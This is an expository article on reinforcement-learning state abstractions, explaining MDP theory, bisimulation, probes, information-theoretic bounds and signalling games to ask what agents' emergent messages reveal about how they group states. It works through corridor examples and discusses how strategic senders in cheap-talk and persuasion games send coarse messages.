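# What language reveals about the state abstractions of reinforcement-learning agents

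## What is a state abstraction, and where does language come in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards which actions to take in its environment. At any moment the environment is in one state, and even simple environments have a great many possible states. An agent that treated each state as a separate case would learn very slowly. Useful agents respond to many different states in the same way, and the resulting grouping of states is the agent's state abstraction. *The Value of Abstraction* gives the example of a hiker for whom being west of the river is one abstract state, though it covers many exact positions.

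Most current agents learn the grouping during training, without a person specifying it. The grouping forms in the activations a neural network uses to encode its input. These are long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret directly, which is why researchers are interested in language. Some agents invent codes to communicate with one another, some learn from human language or speak it, and some researchers train a second model to describe an agent's activations in words. People can study the resulting messages or text for evidence of how the agent divides up its world.

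### A corridor with a key and a door

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor, with a key in the left cell and a locked door in the right cell. It can move left or right, and moving into an end wall leaves it where it was. The agent picks up the key when it enters the left cell. Entering the right cell with the key opens the door, ends the episode and gives a reward of 1. Nothing else gives a reward. The back wall is red in half of the episodes and blue in the other half, but its colour has no effect on what happens.

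A state is the full situation at one moment: the agent's cell, whether it holds the key, and the colour of the wall. The agent is never in the left cell without the key, and the episode ends when it reaches the right cell with the key. That leaves four combinations of cell and key, each of which can occur with either wall colour, so there are eight states, not counting the end of the episode.

The corridor is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model for such problems. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′, a reward function R, a discount factor γ below 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A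 policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent aims to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which later rewards count for less.

One more quantity matters for what follows. The optimal action value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on:

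Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. With γ = 0.9, anyone can fill in the corridor's values by working backwards from the door. A move right from the middle cell with the key pays 1 at once; from the left cell the same reward lies one step further off and is worth 0.9.

| Situation (either wall colour) | Value of moving left | Value of moving right | Best action |
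|---|---|---|---|
| Left cell, key held | 0.81 | 0.90 | right |
| Middle cell, key held | 0.81 | 1.00 | right |
| Middle cell, no key | 0.81 | 0.66 | left |
| Right cell, no key | 0.73 | 0.66 | left |

### What an abstraction can preserve

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state to an abstract state. States that φ maps to the same abstract state form a group. Each state belongs to exactly one group, so the groups form a partition of the states. One partition refines another, or is "finer" than it, if it only splits the other's groups further. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) define φ₁ as finer than φ₂ if φ₂(s) = φ₂(s′) whenever φ₁(s) = φ₁(s′). Their everyday example of abstraction is the skill of opening a door, which doesn't depend on the door's colour or the shape of the key.

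Any such function counts as a state abstraction, including one that merges all eight corridor states into one. An abstraction's usefulness depends on what it preserves when it merges states, and *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five kinds on this basis.

The strictest kind preserves the model, that is, everything about the rewards and the dynamics. Its usual name is bisimulation. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if every action a brings the same expected reward in both, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and the same probability of landing in each group C:

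Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), with both sums over the states s′ in C.

In the corridor, the red and blue versions of each situation pass this test, so the abstraction ignores colour and sorts the eight states into four groups.

A looser kind of abstraction preserves only the optimal action values. In the corridor it yields the same four groups, since no two rows of the table match. A small change in the rules makes the two kinds give different groups. Suppose blue corridors give a reward of 0.405 for picking up the key and only 0.5 at the door. Before the agent has the key, corresponding red and blue states still have identical action values, because the early reward exactly makes up for the smaller later one. Grouping by action values merges these states, leaving six groups. Bisimulation has to keep all eight states separate, because picking up the key gives no reward in a red corridor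 and 0.405 in a blue one.

The loosest kind of abstraction preserves only the optimal action. Under either set of rules, it sorts the corridor's states into two groups: those where the agent has the key and should go right, and those where it lacks the key and should go left. It discards the agent's position as well as the wall colour.

The remaining two kinds fall in between. One preserves the value of every action under every policy, which places it between bisimulation and the optimal action values. The other preserves the best action and its value, but not the values of the other actions. As Abel explains, the five can be ordered from strictest to loosest, and any abstraction that meets one standard also meets the looser ones.

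A state abstraction can keep details that affect only actions the agent should never take. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman built a grid world whose states include a colour. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. The best policy never uses this action. Grouping states by the optimal values of all actions still keeps the colour, because the colour affects the value of the colour-changing action. Grouping states by only the best action and its value drops it.

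Coarse grouping can also lose the Markov property. If we merge the corridor's states by best action, moving right from "key held" sometimes opens the door and sometimes leads back to "key held". Which happens depends on the agent's cell, and so on its earlier moves, which the group no longer records. A finished policy of "right with the key, left without" still works perfectly, but Walsh and colleagues report that standard planning and learning algorithms, run on groups of this loosest kind, can settle on a policy that is not optimal in the original problem. With the other four kinds, the best policy for the groups is also best for the original states.

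### What a trained network has instead

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats a network's internal features as its state abstraction and the remaining layers as the part that turns abstract states into values. Taken literally, this would make most networks' abstractions trivial, because two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations, so nearly every state would be its own group. States can still be more or less similar in a network, but degrees of similarity don't sort them into separate groups. Suppose that two corridor situations count as alike when their action values differ by at most 0.25. Then the left cell with the key is like the middle cell both with and without the key, but those two middle-cell situations are not like each other. Any division into groups therefore depends partly on the observer's choices.

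Even when similarity between states is graded, which states an agent represents as similar can depend on how it learned. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks with the same internal architecture on a maze of six successive two-way choices. One learned with DQN, an algorithm that estimates action values, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both solved the maze, and the researchers compared each network's activations for every pair of states. In the DQN network, similarity was high between states with the same structural role, meaning states that become interchangeable when the actions are relabeled. For example, a corridor with the key on the right and the door on the left has the same role as one with the key on the left and the door on the right. Similarity was low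 between states that shared only a best action. The PPO network showed the reverse. These two groupings barely overlap, since only 5% of the pairs with the same best action also have the same structural role. A third algorithm, which collects data as PPO does but estimates values as DQN does, produced results like DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective causes the difference.

A network also differs from a clean partition in that no single unit has to represent "key held". Networks usually spread such information over many units, so researchers look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some feature of the state from the activations. If a probe predicts the wall's colour correctly in 95% of fresh episodes, where guessing would succeed in 50%, the agent's activations carry information about the colour. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, scores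 a probe by its improvement over guessing as a share of the largest possible improvement, which here is 0.45 out of 0.50, or 90%. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used simple linear probes on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban to predict concepts attached to individual squares of the board.

Probes can also show an abstraction growing coarser. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) applied them to models that planned with skills of different lengths for a simulated ant in a maze. With longer skills, the learned states dropped the ant's posture but kept its position. Probes explained 98% of the variance in position, compared with 90% for shorter skills.

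A successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the agent uses it. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) acknowledges this about its own probes and limits its claims to prediction. To test whether the agent uses the information, Allchin edits the activations along the direction the probe found and checks whether the agent's action changes as expected.

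Networks keep details that the policy doesn't need. Researchers measure how much they keep with two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain its value is. The colour of a wall that is red half the time and blue otherwise has an entropy of 1 bit. If the wall is red nine times in ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. The mutual information of two variables, I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the wall is equally likely to be red or blue, its colour and the network's activations share between 0 bits, when the activations don't vary with the colour, and 1 bit, when they identify it exactly.

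In a common type of agent, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts future reward. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual information to compare the two. In its worked example, an agent accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs only two abstract states, one for each action. The critic needs to track how many parts are left, and its ideal abstraction does not contain enough information to choose the right action. Experiments on 16 video games compared agents whose actor and critic share a representation with agents that have one for each. When the representations were separate, the actor's held 20% less information about which training level the agent was playing, and the critic's held 35% more. An agent with a single shared network can therefore hold a lot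 of information that is irrelevant to its choice of action.

In the assembly line example, even the ideal two-state actor shares some information with the identity of the level, because some levels contain more defective parts than others. Positive mutual information with a feature therefore does not prove that the agent groups states by that feature. Correlations between messages and states can mislead in the same way.

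### Why behaviour is not enough

An observer cannot reliably infer an agent's abstraction from its behavior alone. The twin networks in the maze both reached the goal, but they organized the same states differently. Such differences mattered on the Atari games that Halvagal and colleagues tried, where the algorithms whose representations followed the structure of the environment transferred better to changed conditions.

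Reward is a somewhat better guide to whether an agent encodes the state than this suggests, though not a safe one. Allchin trained agents to steer a hidden state that they never observed directly. In one task the state was whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, and the agent chose only about half of the symbols, while the rest were random. Agents trained with a weak learning algorithm earned 66% of the best achievable reward, about the same as the 67% earned by random play, and probes found no trace of the state in them. Across the experiments, agents only rarely earned high reward without encoding the state, but some encoded it and still played badly.

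Probes can show what an agent represents when its behaviour does not, but they only detect the features someone chose to test for. A probe for wall colour will not reveal that the agent is relying on a scratch on the floor. A readout in language, meaning any text or message from which an observer infers what an agent represents, might bring up distinctions that no one thought to test for. This problem hardly arises when the abstraction is itself a program, as in the agents built on language models that *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes. For a household task of finding and placing objects, the program stores the current location, the containers already searched, the target location, what the agent is carrying and the phase of the task. A person can open the file and read φ. Agents whose abstraction lies in their activations have no such file, so a readout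 in language has to show what they represent.

### Signals and the states behind them

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game that is the simplest model of how a signal can come to carry information about a state. A sender observes the state of the world and picks one of a fixed set of signals. A receiver observes only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players want the receiver to choose it. In the corridor version of the game, the sender observes whether the walker holds the key, and the receiver sees only the signal, A or B, and chooses the walker's next move.

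In a separating equilibrium, the sender uses A for "key" and B for "no key", and the receiver moves right on A and left on B. Swapping the two signals gives an equally good equilibrium, so nothing about A itself makes it mean "key". In a pooling equilibrium, the sender sends A in every state, and the receiver always makes the move that is more often correct. Both would prefer the separating equilibrium, but neither gains by changing alone, because the receiver ignores the signal and the signal carries no information about the state. With more than two states, signals and acts, partial pooling is also possible, where the signals distinguish some states but not others.

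A sender that always uses the same signal for the same state partitions the states into those that get signal A and those that get signal B. This is why messages seem to reveal φ. If the key is held half the time, the separating code carries 1 bit of information about the key and, provided wall colour is independent of the key, none about the colour. The pooling code carries no information about either. But the sender in a pooling equilibrium may still represent the key, and no sender can distinguish four groups of states with a single choice between two signals.

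According to *A Survey on Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), Lewis's game shaped the whole field of research on emergent language, which the survey defines as communication that artificial agents develop by interacting, without anyone programming it in advance. Much of the research uses a variant called the referential game, in which the sender describes a target and the receiver must pick it out from several candidates. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a typical example from 2017. The sender receives two photographs, say of a dog and a car, with the car marked as the target, and emits one symbol from a fixed alphabet. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order. If it points to the car, both agents earn a reward. Over many rounds, training uses the rewards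 to adjust both networks, without anyone telling the agents what a symbol should mean.

### Three kinds of language

Codes of this sort are the first kind of language from which an observer might hope to learn about an agent's abstraction. Their advantage is that the agents had no human text to imitate, so any regularities in the code come from the task, the networks and the training. But the codes are hard to interpret. Lazaridou and Baroni liken deciphering them to linguistic fieldwork with "an alien race". The analyst does not know where one word ends and the next begins, or whether a symbol is used the same way in different contexts.

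Human language is the second kind. An agent may learn from instructions such as "fetch the key", or it may produce sentences, including reasons for what it does. Observers already know what the words mean to people, so they don't have to decipher them. But they may still doubt whether the agent connects "key" with keys in the way people do (the symbol grounding problem), and whether a stated reason played any part in producing the action. For example, an agent could say it is going left for the key when its network responds only to the colour of the wall.

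The third kind comes from outside the agent. A verbalizer is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words, such as "the agent has the key and is heading for the door". The agent doesn't need to communicate, so the method can be used on systems that never had a reason to develop messages. But the description comes from a second network, and it may reflect that network's training rather than the agent's activations. If most of the corridors in its training data had red walls, the verbalizer may mention a red wall even when the activations contain no information about colour.

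## What can messages prove about the distinctions an agent makes?

If an agent computes its messages from its abstract state, any two states in which it sends different messages must be in different groups under φ, but two states in which it sends the same message may or may not share a group.

For the proof, let the message be m(s) = g(φ(s)), where g maps the abstract state to a message. If φ(s) = φ(s′), then g receives the same input, so m(s) = m(s′). Therefore, whenever m(s) ≠ m(s′), φ(s) ≠ φ(s′). Grouping the states by message gives the message partition, which φ must refine. This means φ may split the message groups further, but it can't merge states from different groups.

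Messages therefore set a lower bound on the distinctions the agent represents, but no upper bound, because g can discard any amount of what φ keeps.

The same reasoning applies to actions. Abel writes the policy of an agent with a state abstraction as π(φ(s)), which depends only on the abstract state. If such an agent acts differently in two states, those states must be in different groups.

### Eight states, two messages

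In a two-cell version of the corridor, the key lies in the left cell and the locked door is in the right cell. Picking up the key and opening the door are now separate actions, so the agent has four: pick up, move left, move right and open. It can be in either cell, with or without the key, and the wall can be red or blue, which makes eight states. If all eight are equally likely, identifying the state takes 3 bits.

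| Situation (either wall colour) | Message | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Left cell, no key | "no key" | pick up |
| Right cell, no key | "no key" | move left |
| Left cell, key held | "key" | move right |
| Right cell, key held | "key" | open |

The messages carry 1 bit about the state and the actions carry 2.

Eight states can be divided into groups in 4,140 ways, and each way is a candidate for φ before the agent sends any messages. The messages separate the four states with the key from the four without it. Each set of four can be divided independently in 15 ways, which leaves 15 × 15 = 225 candidates. The actions then split each set into two pairs. Each pair consists of the red and blue versions of one situation, and φ can keep the pair together or split it. With four pairs, 2⁴ = 16 candidates remain.

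In this example the messages add nothing to what the actions show. Every action occurs only with the key or only without it, so watching the agent act in all eight states narrows the candidates to 16 without any messages. Messages help more when they mark a distinction that the policy doesn't need. If the agent sent "red" and "blue" instead, the messages alone would still leave 225 candidates, but messages and actions together would leave only one, in which every state is its own group.

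The number of possible groupings also depends on which states the messages cover. An observer who has received messages only from red corridors can rule out groups that mix red states with and without the key, but learns nothing about the blue states. That leaves 1,694 possible groupings, compared with 225 when the messages cover all the states. The choice of words makes no difference. "A" and "B" would prove as much as "key" and "no key", because an observer can tell that the agent makes a distinction without knowing what it is about.

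The last 16 candidates differ only in their treatment of wall colour. For example, one ignores colour, and another records it only when the agent is about to open the door. All 16 produce the same message and the same action in every state, so even an endless record of messages and actions would fit them all equally well.

To narrow them further, an observer has to look inside the agent, for example with a probe for wall colour. A single probe trained on all eight states would not be enough, because if φ separates the colours in two of the four situations, the probe's accuracy is at most 75%, whichever two they are. A separate probe for each situation would identify the right candidate. Another option is to repaint the wall, hold everything else fixed, and compare the activations before and after. Comparing messages or actions would not help, because repainting changes neither under any of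 the 16 candidates.

An experimenter can also run the test through behaviour, in effect using reward to train a probe. Abel points out that an agent cannot learn a policy that its abstraction cannot express. The experimenter could freeze the layers that compute φ and then reward the agent for moving left at red walls and right at blue ones. If φ merges the colours in some situation, the agent will never do better than chance there.

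Messages show which differences between states a neural network's later layers turn into different outputs. They are informative in this way even though the refinement result can seem trivial for a neural network, whose exact activations already put nearly every state in its own group. If the agent sends different messages for red and blue walls, at least the part that produces the messages responds to the difference, which a successful probe alone would not show.

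### The same bound in bits

Information theory offers a version of the argument that tolerates unreliable messages. The data processing inequality is a theorem about chains in which each step depends only on the one before. Processing a signal, it states, can't increase the information that the signal carries about its source. Here the chain runs from the state to the abstract state to the message, so

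I(s; m) ≤ I(s; φ(s)).

If φ is a fixed function, the right-hand side equals H(φ(s)), the entropy of the abstract state. In the example, this entropy must therefore be at least 1 bit given the agent's messages, and at least 2 bits given its actions. It can be at most 3 bits, but that limit comes from the number of states in the environment, not from the messages.

A total in bits is a much blunter tool than a partition. Of the 4,140 partitions, 4,047 carry at least 1 bit, including the one that sorts states by wall colour and ignores the key. The inequality becomes sharper when the observer applies it to a single feature. Let K stand for whether the agent holds the key. Then

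I(K; m) ≤ I(K; φ(s)).

The messages determine K, so the left-hand side is 1 bit, which is all the information there is about K. So φ(s) must also determine K, which gives the same refinement result as before, with its 225 partitions.

Now suppose the messages match K only nine times in ten, with errors equally common in both directions. The left-hand side falls to about 0.53 bits. The abstract state still carries at least that much information about the key, but we cannot tell from the messages where the errors come from. The agent's abstraction may confuse some states, or it may be perfect while the step from abstraction to message adds noise.

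### When the argument fails

The refinement argument assumes that g is a fixed function. Many agents choose their messages partly at random, because trying different messages helps them learn. Such an agent can send different messages in the same state.

In an extreme case, an agent lumps all eight states together and flips a coin to choose each message. An observer who records one message per state has a 254 in 256 chance of seeing both messages and wrongly concluding that the agent makes a distinction. There is also a 2 in 256 chance that the record will match the key perfectly, if we allow for the two words being swapped.

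When an agent's messages are partly random, researchers can compare how often it sends each one. If the agent sends "key" on 90% of many visits to one state and 10% of many visits to another, φ separates the two states, as long as the randomness doesn't depend on the state by some other route. Researchers can also remove the randomness. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) had their trained sender always emit its most probable symbol, which makes each message a fixed function of the input.

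The abstraction may also be random. Abel describes "soft" state aggregation, in which the agent draws its abstract state from a probability distribution that depends on the true state. The same state can then fall into different groups on different visits, so φ does not define a fixed partition, but the data processing inequality still holds.

A different failure occurs when an agent's message network receives information that its policy does not. Suppose a camera sends the wall's colour only to the message network. The agent can then send "red" or "blue" correctly in every corridor while choosing its actions from an abstraction that omits colour. The messages prove that the message network distinguishes the colours, but not that the policy does. Agents with separate networks for messages and actions can have this problem even when both networks receive the same input, because each can form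 its own φ.

An agent with memory may send different messages in the same state, depending on how it got there. Its φ groups histories rather than momentary states, so a difference in its messages shows only that it distinguishes two histories.

### Why messages fall short of the abstraction

Even when none of these problems arises, a speaker may represent much more than it sends. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender whose abstraction an observer can know without reading its messages. The sender sees one of 21 evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and sends one of 21 messages. The receiver guesses the number, and both lose the square of the error. As it learns, the sender keeps a table with a separate row of estimated payoffs for each number, so it never merges two states.

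The sender's messages do merge some numbers. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations from each of two starting points, one with meaningless messages and one with a perfect code. The sender never ended up with a perfect code, and typically used the same message for several numbers near the ends of the range. Calvano and colleagues trace this to random exploration. Since any message might be random, the receiver guesses closer to the middle. The sender compensates by exaggerating, and so uses the same message for different extreme numbers. Every final code still secured at least 98% of the possible gain from communication, and reducing the randomness much more slowly nearly always led to a perfect code. But in all 2,000 of the original runs, an observer would have been wrong to take the message groups for the sender's whole abstraction.

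Large language models show a similar gap. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures a model's knowledge of a factual question by how often a correct answer is ranked above an incorrect one. The external measure ranks answers by the probabilities the model gives to their words, and the internal measure ranks them using the model's intermediate computations. Models scored higher on the internal measure, with an average relative gap of 40%. For some questions, the internal measure ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

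A small vocabulary alone can create a gap between the distinctions an agent makes and the ones its messages show. An agent with V possible messages can mark at most V groups and transmit at most log₂ V bits at a time. With two messages for eight states, 2 of the 3 bits are lost, even if the agent and its listener fully cooperate. If the state is a continuous quantity, any finite vocabulary is too small. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) makes this point about a model by Jäger and colleagues, in which sender and receiver have a common interest but only finitely many messages. For example, a sender might know a number between 0 and 1 to ten decimal places but have only three messages. To minimize the receiver's expected squared error when all numbers are equally likely, it should divide the range into three equal intervals. Each message then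 carries about 1.58 bits.

Kharitonov and colleagues found that two neural networks trained to play a guessing game exchanged little more information than the receiver needed. The sender sees a random 8-bit number, and the receiver sees the last k of its bits. The sender emits one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024, more than enough for all 256 numbers, and the receiver must output the whole number. To succeed, the messages must carry at least the 8 − k bits the receiver lacks. In runs with over 99% accuracy, the entropy of the messages stayed close to this minimum under three different training methods. When the receiver lacked only 2 bits, the messages carried roughly 2, although the sender still saw all 8.

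The exception was the case in which the receiver saw the whole number and needed nothing from the messages, which still carried considerably more than zero bits. Shuffling the messages at random left performance unchanged, so the receiver was ignoring them, and there was no pressure on the code to become simpler. The refinement argument still applies to such messages, and they can reveal distinctions that a simpler code would omit.

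These measurements compare messages with the sender's input, not its hidden layer, so the missing bits may have been lost before the sender chose a symbol. This is especially plausible in a second game, in which the sender saw pictures of two handwritten digits and the receiver had to name the pair's class. The entropy of the messages was again close to the minimum. Kharitonov and colleagues suggest that the sender does the classification and passes on only the label. If so, its later layers may contain little else, and the messages may come close to matching φ in this game. A probe of the sender would be needed to tell whether the bits were lost before it chose a symbol or were still in its hidden layer and left out of the message.

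Not all codes shrink to the minimum the task requires. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) compared codes from a signalling game across a wide range of settings. Entropy and success at the task were correlated (r = 0.57), but the paper does not call the pattern strict entropy minimization. An observer therefore can't tell from the task's requirements alone how much a speaker left unsaid.

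### When speaker and listener want different things

A speaker may also have a reason to be vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender with private information and a receiver whose action affects them both. Sending a message has no direct effect on either one's payoff, and the receiver can't check whether it is true. In the standard example, the sender knows θ, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses an action y. The receiver's loss is (y − θ)². The sender's loss is (y − θ − b)², so it prefers the action θ + b, where b is its bias.

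Full honesty is unstable in this game. If the receiver believed every report, a sender with a bias of 0.05 that saw 0.50 would report 0.55. The receiver would then do better to discount the reports, which would give the sender a reason to exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval of a partition contains θ. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021) proved the theorem correctly in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

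To find the intervals, write their boundaries as 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. A receiver that knows only the interval does best by choosing its midpoint. A sender whose θ lies exactly on a boundary tᵢ must be indifferent between the messages on either side, because otherwise senders just beside the boundary would switch. Its favourite action, tᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

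tᵢ + b = ½ [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, then N intervals have a total length of Nw + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

For a bias of 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. The intervals have widths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, with cuts at 2/15 and 7/15. The receiver chooses 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15, depending on the message. The sender knows θ exactly, but an observer who sorted the states by message would find three groups and about 1.4 bits of information, and would not learn more if the vocabulary were larger.

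In this model, the widths of a coarse code's intervals are a clue to why the code is coarse. A cooperative sender with only three messages would divide the range equally, at 1/3 and 2/3. The biased sender's intervals get wider towards the top, the direction it wants to push the receiver. This clue is reliable only if all values of θ are equally likely, because an uneven distribution can make even a cooperative sender's intervals unequal.

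In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies the formula to reinforcement-learning agents with partly conflicting rewards. A bias of 0.1 allows two intervals, but a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the messages carry no information. Garrido-Merchán calls this "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed". However, the limit applies to equilibria, which learning agents do not always reach.

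The evidence on what they do instead is mixed. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated the game with a sender and a receiver that both learned. The two settled into equilibrium play, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew. At intermediate biases, the messages were about as informative as in the best or second-best equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues modeled a game in which only the sender learns and the receiver always responds optimally to the sender's current code. They proved that this sender never settles into any equilibrium when the bias is above a small threshold.

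In the simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender grouped the highest numbers under shared messages. Below a cutoff, it used an almost perfect code that kept changing, with each number taking over the message of a higher one. Both sender and receiver did better than in the best equilibrium. So a learning sender can reveal more than the formula allows, but its code is harder to read. An observer who pooled messages from different stages of the cycle would see many messages for the same number and could mistake a precise but changing code for noise.

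A sender can also add noise deliberately. Garrido-Merchán uses the standard example from the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for its messages. A judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely, and 30% of defendants are guilty. To get the most convictions, the prosecutor should report "convict" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A defendant with that report is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60% of all defendants, compared with 30% under full disclosure. The reports carry about 0.28 bits of information about guilt, compared with 0.88 under full disclosure. If the prosecutor knows who is guilty, the data processing inequality therefore gives a correct lower bound on that knowledge that is less than a third of the true figure.

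A speaker can be vague about some things and exact about others. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (2015) extends the model to states with several independent, uniformly distributed coordinates. If the sender's bias affects only one coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals all the others exactly. An agent whose interests differed from the listener's only on wall colour might thus report its position and the key exactly but stay vague about the colour. An observer could not judge from the accuracy of the other reports how precisely the agent represents the colour.

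## How is an invented code read by matching messages to states?

If an agent sends "A" in some states and "B" in others, an observer can tell that the agent distinguishes the two groups of states, but not which feature it uses. The most direct way to find out is to compare each message with the state in which the agent sent it.

### Logging, counting and testing

The observer lets the trained agent run, ideally with random exploration switched off, and logs the full state and the message at every step. Counting then gives an estimate of how likely each state is, given a message:

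p(s | m) = n(s, m) / n(m),

where n(m) is the number of steps with message m, and n(s, m) is the number of those steps in state s. The same formula works for a single feature. If a corridor agent sends A in 400 steps and holds the key in 380 of them, p(key | A) is 0.95. This means something only in comparison with how often the agent holds the key overall. If it holds the key in 95% of all steps, A carries no information about the key.

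Next, the observer groups the states by their most frequent message, marks the groups on a map or table of the environment, and looks for what the states in each group have in common. Finally, the observer tests the resulting dictionary on episodes that were not used to build it. If an agent picked every message at random from a million possibilities, and the observer logged 100 different states once each, almost certainly no message would occur twice. Each message would then match exactly one state and the code would look perfect, but the dictionary would be useless on new episodes.

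In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) matched messages to states for pairs of agents that forage on a 5×5 grid. Each agent sees only the cells around it, and the two must pick up items together in the order the items appeared. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 3,500 sequences of messages and tested it on 1,500 others. It did better than chance at predicting where the items were and when they had appeared.

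In a related game, two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded in 98.7% of episodes together, but in 6.5% when paired with copies of themselves. Each had learned to interpret its partner's code but used a different one for its own messages. A dictionary built from one agent's messages may therefore be wrong for its partner's.

A dictionary can also miss what the listener gets from context. Suppose the listener in the two-cell corridor can see which cell the walker is in. The speaker could then use A for both "pick up the key" and "open the door", since only one of these is possible in each cell. An observer who saw only the messages would find A ambiguous, although it has only one meaning once the cell is known. More generally, *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) predicts that a code will look more "imperfect" to such an observer the more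 it depends on context. Logging the context as well, and estimating p(s | m) separately for each context, addresses this problem.

### Mapping the signals of navigating agents

In *Learning to cooperate*, Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020) studied agents simple enough that every goal location could be matched to a symbol. A sender sees the location of a goal on a 5×5 grid and sends one symbol. A receiver starts in the centre and sees the symbol and its own location, but not the goal. Both earn a reward of 1 if the receiver reaches the goal before the episode ends. Because an episode can end at random after any step, shorter paths are more likely to earn the reward. After training, the researchers turned off exploration, showed the sender every possible goal and coloured each goal's cell by the symbol the sender chose.

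Each symbol generally covered a cluster of neighbouring cells. In a layout with four rooms and four symbols, the clusters matched the rooms. In another layout, with three symbols, one symbol covered everything to the left of the centre. When two senders had two symbols each, they often divided the grid along different axes, with one signalling up or down and the other left or right.

The sender's input lists each cell as a separate entry and doesn't show which cells are neighbours, so the clusters must come from the task, in which neighbouring goals require similar walks. With nine symbols, goals that shared a symbol mostly lay on the same shortest path from the centre. Such goals require the same action at every step until the receiver arrives, so this grouping resembles the loosest kind of state abstraction, which preserves only the best action. Consistent with this, performance stopped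 improving at roughly the number of symbols needed to name one shortest path to every goal, which was four in one layout and eight in the others.

An observer could thus describe the same symbol as a place ("upper left") or as a route ("go up, then left"). Kajić and colleagues also recorded which way the receiver would move from each cell after each symbol. With four symbols in an empty room, every symbol made the receiver walk through the cells of that symbol's region one by one, so it worked as a search instruction for the receiver, whatever it stood for in the sender.

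With only four symbols for 24 goals, these maps may be much coarser than the sender's own abstraction.

### Scoring a whole code

Maps become impractical when messages are long or states have many features, so researchers often summarize the match in a single number. The most common is topographic similarity, which measures whether similar states get similar messages. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) took it over from work by Brighton and Kirby on the evolution of language. The analyst measures the distance between the two states in every pair, does the same for their messages, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances:

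topographic similarity = ρ(d(sᵢ, sⱼ), d(mᵢ, mⱼ)), over all pairs i, j.

The correlation ρ is 1 if the pairs have the same order in both lists and −1 if the order is reversed. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) gives two typical distances for discrete messages: the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two messages differ, and the Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits that turn one message into the other.

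Here are two possible codes for the two-cell corridor, ignoring wall colour:

| Situation | Code 1 | Code 2 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cell, no key | aa | aa | pick up |
| Left cell, key held | ab | ab | move right |
| Right cell, no key | ba | bb | move left |
| Right cell, key held | bb | ba | open |

The four situations form six pairs. Four pairs differ in one feature, either cell or key, and two pairs differ in both. In code 1, each pair's messages differ in as many positions as its situations differ in features, so the topographic similarity is 1. In code 2, the messages differ in only one position for both pairs that differ in two features, but in both positions for two of the other four pairs, so the topographic similarity is −0.5.

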